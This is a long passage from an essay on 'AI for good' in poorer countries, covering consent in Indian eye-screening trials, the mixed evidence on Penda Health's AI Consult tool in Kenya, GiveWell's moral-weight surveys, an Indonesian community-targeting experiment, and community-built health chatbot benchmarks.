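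At a small local clinic, an assistant took six images of each patient's retinas and sent them to a larger hospital. Staff there graded the images by hand and compared their diagnosis with the algorithm's. If the diagnoses matched, the patient received the result. If not, a doctor reviewed the case, and the correction went back into the system. The same visit treated the patient and helped develop the product, which saved the company the cost of a separate study.

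The patients signed consent forms. One asked for a photocopy to take home, because a child in the family could read English. The nurse refused and offered a version in Tamil. When Radhakrishnan asked whether the form made sense, the patient read it and answered, "I don't know". A data scientist at the technology company admitted they had never seen how the hospitals obtained consent. According to Radhakrishnan, patients who declined had no other care available, and the doctors could not agree on who would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

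Chowdhury (2025), in *'AI for Good' shouldn't become the new innovation arbitrage*, describes the incentive behind such arrangements. "Innovation arbitrage" means exploiting gaps in regulation to test questionable technology where failures have few consequences for the company. In the full essay, printed in Compiler's *AI Action Summit Edition* (2025), Chowdhury accuses Uber of testing manipulative algorithms on drivers in the countries with the weakest labour laws. A company can use what it learns to improve the product for richer markets, where laws would have prevented the experiment.

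However, somebody has to test a medical tool on the kind of people it will serve. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* lists the lack of local training data, which held up Tanzania's road-repair project, as one of the main barriers to useful AI in poorer countries. If companies stopped testing in India, Indian patients would get tools designed for other populations. The eye clinics also had a safeguard, since both people and the algorithm graded the images. Some patients may have received a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

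Critics therefore object mainly to the terms of the testing. Radhakrishnan wants hospitals to declare their trials, keep them physically separate from treatment and offer other care to patients who refuse. Chowdhury wants funders to pay for safety testing suited to each place. Radhakrishnan also borrows a question from Virginia Eubanks, who writes about automated welfare systems: would people tolerate the tool if its makers aimed it at those who aren't poor? Salta's officials probably wouldn't visit wealthy families to ask about their daughters' pregnancies.

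### The colonial comparison

Colonial powers also said they were doing good, by bringing civilisation and technology to people who supposedly lacked them. Mohamed finds traces of the same attitudes in AI for good. Researchers assume that knowledge flows from their laboratories to places without it, that they should build things on other people's behalf, and that a system made in one country will work in another. Scholars call such remnants of colonial thinking "coloniality". These assumptions are easier to hold because research is concentrated in rich countries. Mohamed puts the number of researchers per million people at roughly 4,000 in Britain and 40 in Ghana.

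Hagerty and colleagues also argue that the Salta platform is a continuation of puericulture, a branch of eugenics that Argentine doctors promoted in the early twentieth century. Its practitioners closely monitored mothers to improve the population. The best evidence for the connection is that Albino, in his writing, repeats a nineteenth-century slogan about populating the country and calls for "people of quality". But Hagerty and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far Albino was personally involved in the system, so the evidence that the ideas are similar is stronger than the evidence that the platform descends directly from puericulture.

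In Salta, an American company supplied the technology, but Argentine politicians promoted it and used it on other Argentines, including the Indigenous Wichí, so this case too is more than a rich country imposing technology on a poor one. Elsewhere, governments and researchers in the Global South want AI for their own reasons, as Rwanda's technology minister did. Mohamed helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that strengthens AI research across Africa, and wants laboratories to learn from the places they usually instruct. Mesa Vélez (2025), in *Rupturing "AI for Good"*, takes a feminist and decolonial view of projects against gender-based violence, but also acknowledges evidence that AI may help. The colonial comparison is useful when it identifies a habit that people can change, but applying it to every foreign-funded project would mean condemning tuberculosis screening for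 refugees in Chad along with the system in Salta.

### Reform the phrase or drop it

Most of these critics want to reform AI for good. Mohamed wants each project to pursue a specific change, set out the steps towards it and measure who gains and who is left out. One of Mohamed's examples is AirQo, which predicts air quality in Uganda with low-cost sensors at 65 locations. Moorosi, Sefala and Luccioni (2023), in *AI for Whom*, want to refocus the field on sustainability, including the effects of AI itself. Daly (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, wants to judge AI by how much it adds to society's well-being and especially to the power of the most marginalised. Moore proposes the humbler name "AI for not bad", because even a useful system has drawbacks, such as the energy it consumes and the badly paid work of labelling its data.

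Birhane would abandon the term. Birhane says that small organisations building technology for their own communities do excellent work, but rarely call it AI for social good and get little credit. Birhane wants support to go to these organisations, and governments to demand sound evidence of benefits before they adopt what large companies offer.

Defenders reply that some bad projects do not make the whole category bad, just as a dangerous drug does not make all medicine bad. This is logically correct, but it does not establish how common bad projects are. There are other cases like Salta's. According to APC, a network that campaigns on internet rights, a study of six Latin American countries by the Brazilian group Coding Rights found 24 public-sector AI projects likely to harm gender equality. Critics can cite these cases and defenders can cite ones like AirQo, but such examples do not show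 what share of all projects do more good than harm.

Caution also has drawbacks. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests in an article on education that society may lose more from useful products that nobody creates than from the harms of new technology. It also warns in the article that harmful uses can spread so widely that they far outweigh the good ones.

Dropping the phrase would not have prevented the Salta project, whose official name did not include it, but Birhane's demand for evidence might have. Gathering evidence takes time, which the refugees in Chad may not have. In Salta, a delay would have done the girls very little harm, because nobody had said what help they would get once the system identified them.

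## How can the same AI tool count as both a success and a failure?

Birhane wants governments to demand evidence of benefit before they adopt an AI tool. AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya, has more of that evidence than most. One large study found that clinicians who used it made fewer errors. A randomised trial then found no clear benefit to patients. Both findings can be correct because the studies measured success differently.

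### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi for low- and middle-income families. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and often has no senior colleague to ask. The officer types notes into an electronic record during the visit. After each section, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor mistakes.

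The model's reply appears as a traffic light, which the officer sees but the patient does not. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool then displayed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect.

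### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 of those visits and marked the errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The researchers calculated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year.

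The physicians judged the notes and never met the patients. AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so an officer could get a better mark by typing more, without treating anyone differently. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI selected the physicians, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

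A study of a similar tool in Nigeria, by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, suggests that the worry about notes is serious. According to the AEA RCT Registry, academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the treatment plans that health workers had made with AI, but physicians working on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

Judgements of safety can differ just as much. Penda's own quality team checked 100 replies from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none that were unsafe. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used that version. The panel found harmful advice in 7.8 percent of visits, and found that the tool had reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 8 percent. Follow-up reviews found no patient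 whom the harmful advice had hurt.

Korom and colleagues looked for a benefit to patients. Penda's staff called patients eight days after their visit and asked how they felt. Among those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. That gap could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

### The randomised trial

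The trial was a more serious attempt to find out whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They call the tools in the two studies almost identical, although EconoTimes described the trial's system as separate.

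The main measure, or primary outcome, was treatment failure within 14 days. A patient counted as a treatment failure after any of the following:

- a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care
- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription, a late referral or death

Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met the definition. Neither the patients nor the assistants knew who had been treated with the tool's help.

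Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Because that range includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure.

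### More failures, but a "23% decrease"

Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which it said was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave treatment failure rates of 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. Readers would think failures had fallen if they saw only the first report, but risen slightly if they saw only the second.

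The 23 percent comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which is 23 percent below 1. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. Before adjustment, the odds were about 8 percent higher with the tool.

Adjustment can reverse the direction because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, which left the two groups of patients unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients in the analysis saw an officer with AI Consult and only 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where more patients had the tool, its overall failure rate can look worse even if it reduces failures at every clinic.

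An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 5 failures in 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 95 failures in 4,000 (2.4%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Something similar probably explains the result from Agweyu and colleagues, who adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

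The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but "23% decrease" makes a small and uncertain effect sound large. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. PATH's Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

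### One tool, eight verdicts

The trial's panel of family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patients in both groups gave a median satisfaction score of 4 out of 5, which is unsurprising because they could not see the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The four cents excludes the cost of building the software and, in the 2025 study, of the coaching that persuaded clinicians to pay attention to it.

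| Measure | Study | Result with AI Consult | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic and treatment errors in notes | Korom and colleagues | 16% and 13% fewer | Success |
| Patients not feeling better after 8 days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8%, against 4.3% without | No clear difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.2%, against 2.0% without; adjusted odds 23% lower | Benefit not shown |
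| Hospital admission or death | Agweyu and colleagues | 14 patients, against 17 without | Too few to tell |
| Quality of notes | Agweyu and colleagues | Better diagnoses, plans and detail | Success |
| Patient satisfaction | Agweyu and colleagues | 4 out of 5 in both groups | No difference |
| Correct use of antibiotics | Agweyu and colleagues | Similar in both groups | No clear difference |
| Running cost | Agweyu and colleagues | 4 cents for the model, 15 cents saved on antibiotics | Success, on these costs alone |

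By the headline measure of Horizon 1000, the number of clinics reached, AI Consult would have succeeded on the day Penda switched it on.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a moment in time. A newer model might well give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it. The panel rated about 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts from the trial as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of those cases.

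### Adding up the benefits

Anyone who wants a single verdict has to combine these measures, and that means deciding how much each one matters. The overall benefit, B, can be written as a weighted sum:

B = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is how much the tool improves one outcome, and each w is the value of one unit of that improvement. If B is above zero, the tool is better than no tool. A trial can estimate the x's, but the w's have to come from somebody's judgement.

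For every 1,000 patients, the results in Korom and colleagues imply about 55 fewer diagnostic errors in the notes, and the pessimistic end of the trial's range is one extra treatment failure. Suppose only these two outcomes count, and each avoided error has a weight of 1. If a treatment failure is 10 times as bad as an error, the net benefit B is 55 − 10 = 45, and the clinic should keep the tool. If a failure is 100 times as bad, B is 55 − 100 = −45, and the clinic should switch it off. Somebody who cares only about whether patients recover might give errors in the notes no weight, and would also switch it off.

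On the trial's central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, the tool improves both outcomes, so it counts as a success whatever positive weights people give them. But people could still disagree once cost is included. Suppose AI Consult, including software and coaching, cost $2 per patient after any savings. That would be $2,000 per 1,000 patients, or $400 for each failure avoided. A health ministry that values avoiding a failure at $1,000 would buy the tool, while one that values it at $100 would spend the money on something else.

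### Who chose treatment failure?

The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. According to the published article, the foundation had no role in the design. The foundation also helps pay for NPR's global health coverage, as NPR disclosed in its report. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

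The researchers who designed the study and its measures included staff from PATH, Penda, the University of Birmingham and Kenyan research organisations, so outsiders did not simply impose a standard on Kenya. The article credits local researchers and clinicians with helping to conceive the trial, but does not mention patients among them. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the protocol, describes patients as people the researchers would phone and survey. The researchers may have consulted patients about the outcome without mentioning it in either document.

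PATH had sensible reasons for the choice. One aim of the trial at its launch was to spare patients unnecessary repeat visits (PATH, 2025), and treatment failure captures some of those. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH also paid two academics to work out what adding a reduction in serious harm as a second primary outcome would require. Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that the trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend it.

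Agweyu and colleagues write that there remains "an open question around what is the most appropriate primary outcome" for a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. Measures for a single disease miss most of what such a tool does, and measuring the outcomes that matter most requires trials that are often too large to run.

### Are health outcomes neutral?

A doctor might reply that this is a technical problem and patients don't need a vote on it, because everyone wants to get well and a trial that measures whether they do is neutral.

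Much of this is right. Whether AI Consult prevents deaths is a matter of fact, and a community vote can't change it. Nearly everyone also agrees that fewer deaths are better. If a cheap tool clearly saved lives and made nothing else worse, there would be little point in asking patients to rank the outcomes first.

Researchers can't measure "health" until they have decided which events count, over what period and how heavily. The trial's definition doesn't mention weights, but counting every failure equally is still a choice of weights, and it means that a patient who comes back with the same cough counts as much as one who dies. There were 196 failures, but only 31 patients in the analysis went into hospital or died, so less serious events made up most of the total.

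The trial's two-week period is long enough to see whether a chest infection clears up, but high blood pressure can go untreated for years before it causes a stroke. A baby with an undetected heart defect might also seem well for two weeks, so the trial could have missed the benefit of an alert like Njeri's. The definition may also miss some failures, such as a patient who stays ill at home because a second visit to the clinic costs too much, and so never returns with unresolved symptoms.

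A clinician who withholds antibiotics from a feverish child, thinking the cause is probably a virus, helps to slow the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. Everyone benefits from that, but the child bears the small risk that the clinician is wrong. Medical training can help clinicians estimate that risk, but it can't determine how much of it a parent should accept for other people's sake.

Doctors know much more than most patients about how likely each outcome is, but they have no special knowledge of how many wasted trips to a clinic are as bad as a night in hospital. A parent who loses a day's pay for every trip may give a different answer from a salaried physician. Patients would also disagree among themselves. Some might choose the same outcome as the researchers, while others might care most about the bill. In the 2025 study, patients paid cash at about 44 percent of visits. The trial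 compared spending on medicines, but only in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

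## What do people choose when they are asked to set the standard?

Some researchers have asked poor people how they would weigh one outcome against another, or have let them write or mark the test. Their answers sometimes differ a lot from the experts'.

### Saving lives or raising incomes

GiveWell, an American organisation that advises donors, compares charities that do very different things, such as preventing malaria and handing out cash, by giving each outcome a "moral weight", like the w's in the sum for AI Consult. A weight of 1 is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell used to ask its staff for their weights and take the median. Its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) lists the August 2019 weights for preventing a death as 47 for a child under five and 85 for anyone older.

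By then GiveWell was paying the research organisation IDinsight $474,374 to ask people in extreme poverty the same questions (GiveWell, *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*). Interviewers spoke to 1,820 people in four parts of Ghana and Kenya, fewer than half of whom could read and write (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*). The respondents resembled the people GiveWell's charities serve, but the interviewers did not choose them from the charities' beneficiaries.

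In one of the survey's two main methods, the interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. Respondents said how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments over the ten years. For people aged five and over, the average was about $169. If 1,000 people each paid that much, together they would spend $169,000 to prevent five deaths, or about $33,800 a death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. For children under five, the value was about $40,800.

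In the other method, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then raised the number of families in the second programme, up to 10,000. Fifty-four percent of respondents switched to the programme with more cash at some point, 38 percent never gave up the extra child's life, even for $10 million in cash, and 8 percent always chose the cash.

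IDinsight converted the answers into GiveWell's units:

| Source of the weights | Doubling one person's consumption for a year | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a death at five or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 1 | 47 | 85 |
| Respondents paying for a medicine | 1 | 143 | 118 |
| Respondents choosing for their community | 1 | 318 | 167 |

With both methods, respondents valued lives more highly relative to income than the staff had. They also put young children ahead of older people, while the staff had done the reverse. GiveWell had thought respondents might favour adults, because families depend on them for care and income.

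Using the respondents' weights instead of the staff's would not always change which charity a donor should choose. In one of GiveWell's examples, $3,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or roughly double the yearly consumption of three very poor households. Households in the survey averaged 8.5 people, so the cash would double consumption for about 25 people. Under both sets of weights, saving a child's life is worth more than that, so malaria prevention is the better choice. But if the same money could double consumption for 100 people, the cash would be the better choice under the staff's weights, while malaria prevention would still be better under the respondents'.

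### How far to trust the answers

Only about 34 percent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is the larger risk. IDinsight excluded the 37 percent who failed its comprehension checks from the main results on paying for medicine. Even among those who passed, people asked first about a medicine that prevented twice as many deaths offered only 48 percent more than people asked first about the weaker one, whereas the method assumes they would offer twice as much. A survey that asked only about the stronger medicine would therefore have put the value of a life about a quarter lower than one that asked only about the weaker medicine. Redfern and colleagues note that well-educated people also struggle with the scale of small risks.

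Respondents found the community choices easier to follow, but these also led to an absurd result, in which the statistical model gave people over 40 a negative value, as if their deaths were a benefit. No respondent argued for this in interviews, and Redfern and colleagues treat the negative value as a sign of how strongly people favoured the young.

The respondents who never switched also differed in their reasons. Some said life was sacred and could not be compared with money. Others doubted that anyone would hand out or use the cash properly, which is a worry about the programme rather than a judgement about the value of income. In Ghana 52 percent never switched, compared with 24 percent in Kenya, so "the poor" did not give GiveWell a single answer to adopt.

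Some people may have wanted to look good to the interviewer. Poor households tend to pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests they value health less than they told IDinsight. But they may not know how well the medicine works, or may have no cash on the day.

IDinsight tried again in 2025, with small pilots in Kenya and India. It gave people time to think and rewarded some kinds of answer, but neither these changes nor its other refinements made the answers more consistent. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents still said no number of cash payments would outweigh one more child's life. When the alternative to cash was family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused the cash at any amount. The format of the question may provoke such refusals, but a similar share of Kenyans refused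 six years earlier, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

GiveWell raised its weight for preventing a young child's death from about 50 to 100, partly because of the survey and partly because of other arguments for favouring health. It revised the balance between age groups in 2020 and explained how in an internal document that it later published. The new balance was based 60 percent on the views of about 70 of its largest donors, 10 percent on one staff member's earlier weights, and 30 percent on years of life lost, a standard measure that partly stood in for the survey (GiveWell, 2020). GiveWell wrote of the survey, "We don't really trust the results", and added that valuing a life at over $10 million does not help in dividing a budget.

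IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* is generous in suggesting that GiveWell might be "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations". The respondents influenced the weights, but this was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because GiveWell decided how much their answers would count and had decided beforehand that the survey would be about deaths and income.

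### A village meeting against a formula

In an experiment in Indonesia, villagers' answers determined who received money. The government wanted to pay poor households but had no reliable record of their incomes. Its earlier cash programme had missed many poor families and paid many who were not poor. Complaints about this led more than 2,000 village officials to refuse to take part.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared three ways of choosing recipients in 640 neighbourhoods, which had 54 households on average. Each chosen household would get a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage for a labourer. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and the researchers assigned one of three methods to each neighbourhood at random:

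- a formula, which predicted each household's consumption from 49 facts such as the type of roof, the motorbike and the head of the household's schooling
- a meeting, at which residents ranked every household from richest to poorest
- a hybrid, in which residents held the meeting but officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom of the list

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the best-off and the other for the poorest. The facilitator held up two cards, each with a household's name, and asked which household was better off, then placed each further card by comparing it with those already on the string. On average, 45 percent of households attended, and the ranking took about an hour and 40 minutes.

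The researchers had already surveyed what a sample of households consumed. They counted an error whenever a household below a line of about $2 a day per person got nothing, or one above the line got paid. The formula misclassified about 30 percent of households, and the meetings and the hybrid each misclassified about 33 percent. Most of the extra errors involved households near the line. Among the very poorest, the meetings did at least as well as the formula. In a simulation with payments as large as the national programme's, poverty fell from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and 32.0 percent with the meetings. The difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

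Residents liked the meetings much better. They left an average of 1.7 complaints in the comment box where the formula decided and 0.6 where the meeting did. About 94 percent of neighbourhood heads thought the meeting was an appropriate method, compared with 57 percent for the formula. Meetings were also cheaper, at $65 per village against $146.

The hybrid gave residents the same kind of meeting but let the formula override their decisions. It drew fewer complaints than the formula alone, and neighbourhood heads were happier, but ordinary residents who answered the follow-up survey were no more satisfied. A meeting was apparently not enough to satisfy them if they did not make the final decision.

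### Two ideas of poverty

Alatas and colleagues found no sign that the meetings' extra errors came from local leaders steering money to their friends. They restricted half of the meetings to a few people chosen by the neighbourhood head, such as teachers and religious leaders, and the error rate was the same as in the open meetings. Where residents held the final say, leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money than under the formula. Tiredness may have contributed a little to the errors, since residents judged the first few households more accurately than the formula did but got worse as the meeting went on.

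The best explanation is that residents had a different idea of poverty. Before the experiment, the researchers had privately asked people to rank some of their neighbours and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then correlated these rankings with each method's lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The meetings' lists matched the consumption survey less closely than the formula's did (about 0.39 against 0.45), but they matched the neighbours' private rankings much more closely (0.75 against 0.51) and people's ratings of themselves somewhat more closely (about 0.45 against 0.34).

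Residents gave more weight to whether a household could earn a living. If a widow's household and another household consumed the same amount, residents tended to think the widow's was poorer. She might be living on savings or help from relatives, which the consumption figure would not show. Residents' rankings also contained information about their neighbours' consumption that the formula's 49 facts had missed, so the rankings did not simply reflect ignorance of what neighbours consumed.

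Some of the meetings' "errors" are therefore disagreements with the government about who is poor. Of the studies described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that the people concerned used a different standard, because the researchers assigned the methods at random and checked the main rival explanations. The match between the meetings' lists and the neighbours' private rankings is less surprising, since the same neighbourhood produced both. The payment was also small, and people might rank less honestly if they stood to gain as much as the national programme had paid, about $10 a month.

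*Community concepts of poverty*, a study of who should get free health insurance in Ghana, similarly found that two official methods agreed more with each other on who was poorest than either did with the villagers' own ranking.

AI systems can inherit the official definition of poverty. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* tested whether phone records could identify the poorest 29 percent of people in Togo. Its main test with an in-person survey counted people as truly poor if their consumption was lowest. An algorithm could do very well on that test and still pass over a widow whom her neighbours would have put first.

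### Who wrote and marked the test of Indian health chatbots?

Samiksha, from a Sanskrit word for a thorough review, is a way of testing chatbots with help from the people who might use them. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India, a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, and Karya, which pays people across India for data work, organised the trial, and different people did each part of the work.

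The topics came from interviews with five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. Each sent a director or other senior staff member, who took part unpaid. The researchers sorted what they heard into 15 themes and broadened these into eight topics, including injuries and infections, reproductive health, and care for older people.

Fifteen of Karya's workers then wrote 810 questions from scratch and adapted another 780 from the logs of a chatbot already in use. Eleven were women, all 15 were between 19 and 36, and all but one had been to university, so they were not a cross-section of rural India. But a foreign exam-writer would probably not have thought of their questions. One worker had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but the hospital's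 doctors prevent it.

The researchers' examples influenced what the workers asked. After seeing a sample question about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. A sample about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy led to a question about papaya.

The researchers also chose the four marking criteria, based on the organisations' comments. The criteria were whether an answer was clear, whether it was helpful, whether it seemed accurate, and whether it was complete without being long-winded. One organisation favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted full and accurate answers with references. Several cautioned that they could not speak for users.

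Finally, 23 workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, marked answers from the language models Qwen3, Sarvam-M and Llama 3.1. The workers first used the four criteria, then compared pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred, with no guidance on what made an answer good. This second task came closest to letting them apply their own standard. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also marked the answers.

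The workers and both AI judges ranked Llama last. In the paired comparisons, the workers preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The AI judges gave nearly every answer high marks, but the workers were stricter about missing information, factual mistakes and poor use of their language. The workers' marks for individual answers correlated at only about 0.13 with those of either AI judge, compared with 0.40 between the two AI judges. A developer who relied on AI marking alone would have missed much of what bothered the workers.

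No doctors marked the answers in this trial, so these results don't show that the workers disagreed with doctors. The workers judged accuracy from general knowledge, and a confident answer about diabetes can seem right to a layperson but still be dangerous. They were much better able to judge whether an answer made sense in Kannada or suited someone who lives with her parents-in-law.

The organisers later ran Samiksha on a larger scale. In early 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reported more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, with over 100,000 human evaluations. This time the organisers showed a sample of the workers' judgements to experts and civil-society partners, who they said agreed with the workers on the quality of answers. They did not publish a figure for the agreement or scores for the models. If they are right,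 ordinary users and local experts may share a standard that most existing tests leave out.

The same post illustrates what such a standard might include. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A chatbot answers in English, correctly citing the relevant section of the law. A helpline counsellor would more likely ask whether she wants to talk to someone, and give her a confidential number she can call at any time of night.

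### Questions, standards and launch decisions

In Rwanda, community health workers supplied the questions and experts set the standard. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues recruited 101 of these workers in four districts. Over three weeks, the workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, based on typical cases. Nurses rejected those that were inaudible, incomplete or in the wrong format, leaving 5,609. The health workers got a smartphone and their travel costs but no pay for their time, while the nurses earned about 48 US cents for each question they checked.

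Other clinicians and five language models then answered the questions. Expert evaluators marked a sample of about 500 on 11 measures, adapted from those Google had used for its own medical model. After consulting people in Rwanda, the researchers added or adapted two measures, one of understanding of the local context and one of bias against particular groups. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and outscored the general practitioners by 0.83 points. As in the first AI Consult study, though, the experts judged only text.

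The experts seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, but the health workers might not have. An organisation in Hamna and colleagues' study found that community health workers in India like concise answers, while patients and carers want longer, more reassuring ones. The Rwandan workers may also prefer concise answers, in which case the gap between the models and the clinicians might have been smaller had the workers done the marking. They supplied every question in the test, but in the published study they had no part in marking the answers.

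In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI-made pictures of culturally important objects were appropriate. The researchers, some of whom belonged to the three communities studied, chose the objects, including a guide cane for blind people in Britain, a racing boat from Kerala and a board game from Tamil Nadu. In hour-long online workshops, 27 people from the communities explained how each object should and should not look. The researchers turned their comments into a marking guide, or rubric, and explored having an AI model apply it.

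Here the participants shaped the standard but did not choose what to test. The method is easy to repeat because a rubric can be used on thousands of pictures. But a person who explains exactly how someone holds a guide cane may have no control over whether a model applies that knowledge correctly. The researchers found several limitations in the AI judges, and the workers' disagreement with AI judges in India is another reason to check the marking by hand.

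| Project | Who supplied the questions or objects? | Who set the standard? | Did participants decide on launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha's first trial (Hamna and colleagues) | Karya's workers, on topics drawn from five organisations | Researchers, from the organisations' comments; workers used their own preferences when comparing pairs | No |
| Rwandan question set (Rutunda and colleagues) | Community health workers | Researchers, who adapted Google's measures after local consultation | No |
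| Images of cultural objects (Johnson and colleagues) | Researchers | Community members, through a rubric the researchers wrote | No |

A group can hold one of these three powers without holding either of the others. The Rwandan health workers supplied thousands of questions but did not set the standard, and the people in the image workshops shaped a standard for objects that others had picked. Neither group gained any say over whether a company or ministry puts a model into use. A developer could still launch a chatbot after publishing its poor score on Samiksha.

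An institution can also have the power to decide on a launch without having the other powers. A health ministry with the legal authority can block a chatbot based on a test that foreign experts wrote. The Indonesian residents' binding power was narrower. In the neighbourhoods where the meeting had the final say, their ranking determined who was paid, but the government had already fixed the size of the payment and the number of recipients.

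## Why should the people affected decide?

The Indonesian villagers and the people GiveWell surveyed often disagreed with officials and experts about what matters most. That disagreement doesn't settle whose view should prevail. Someone who wants communities to decide may hold any of three beliefs:

- A community's considered judgement makes a system beneficial. If its members think the system over and reject it, then it is no benefit to them, and no outsider can correct them.
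- A system is beneficial or not whatever anyone thinks, and the community is the best judge of which.
- A community has a right to decide what happens to it, even when it decides wrongly.

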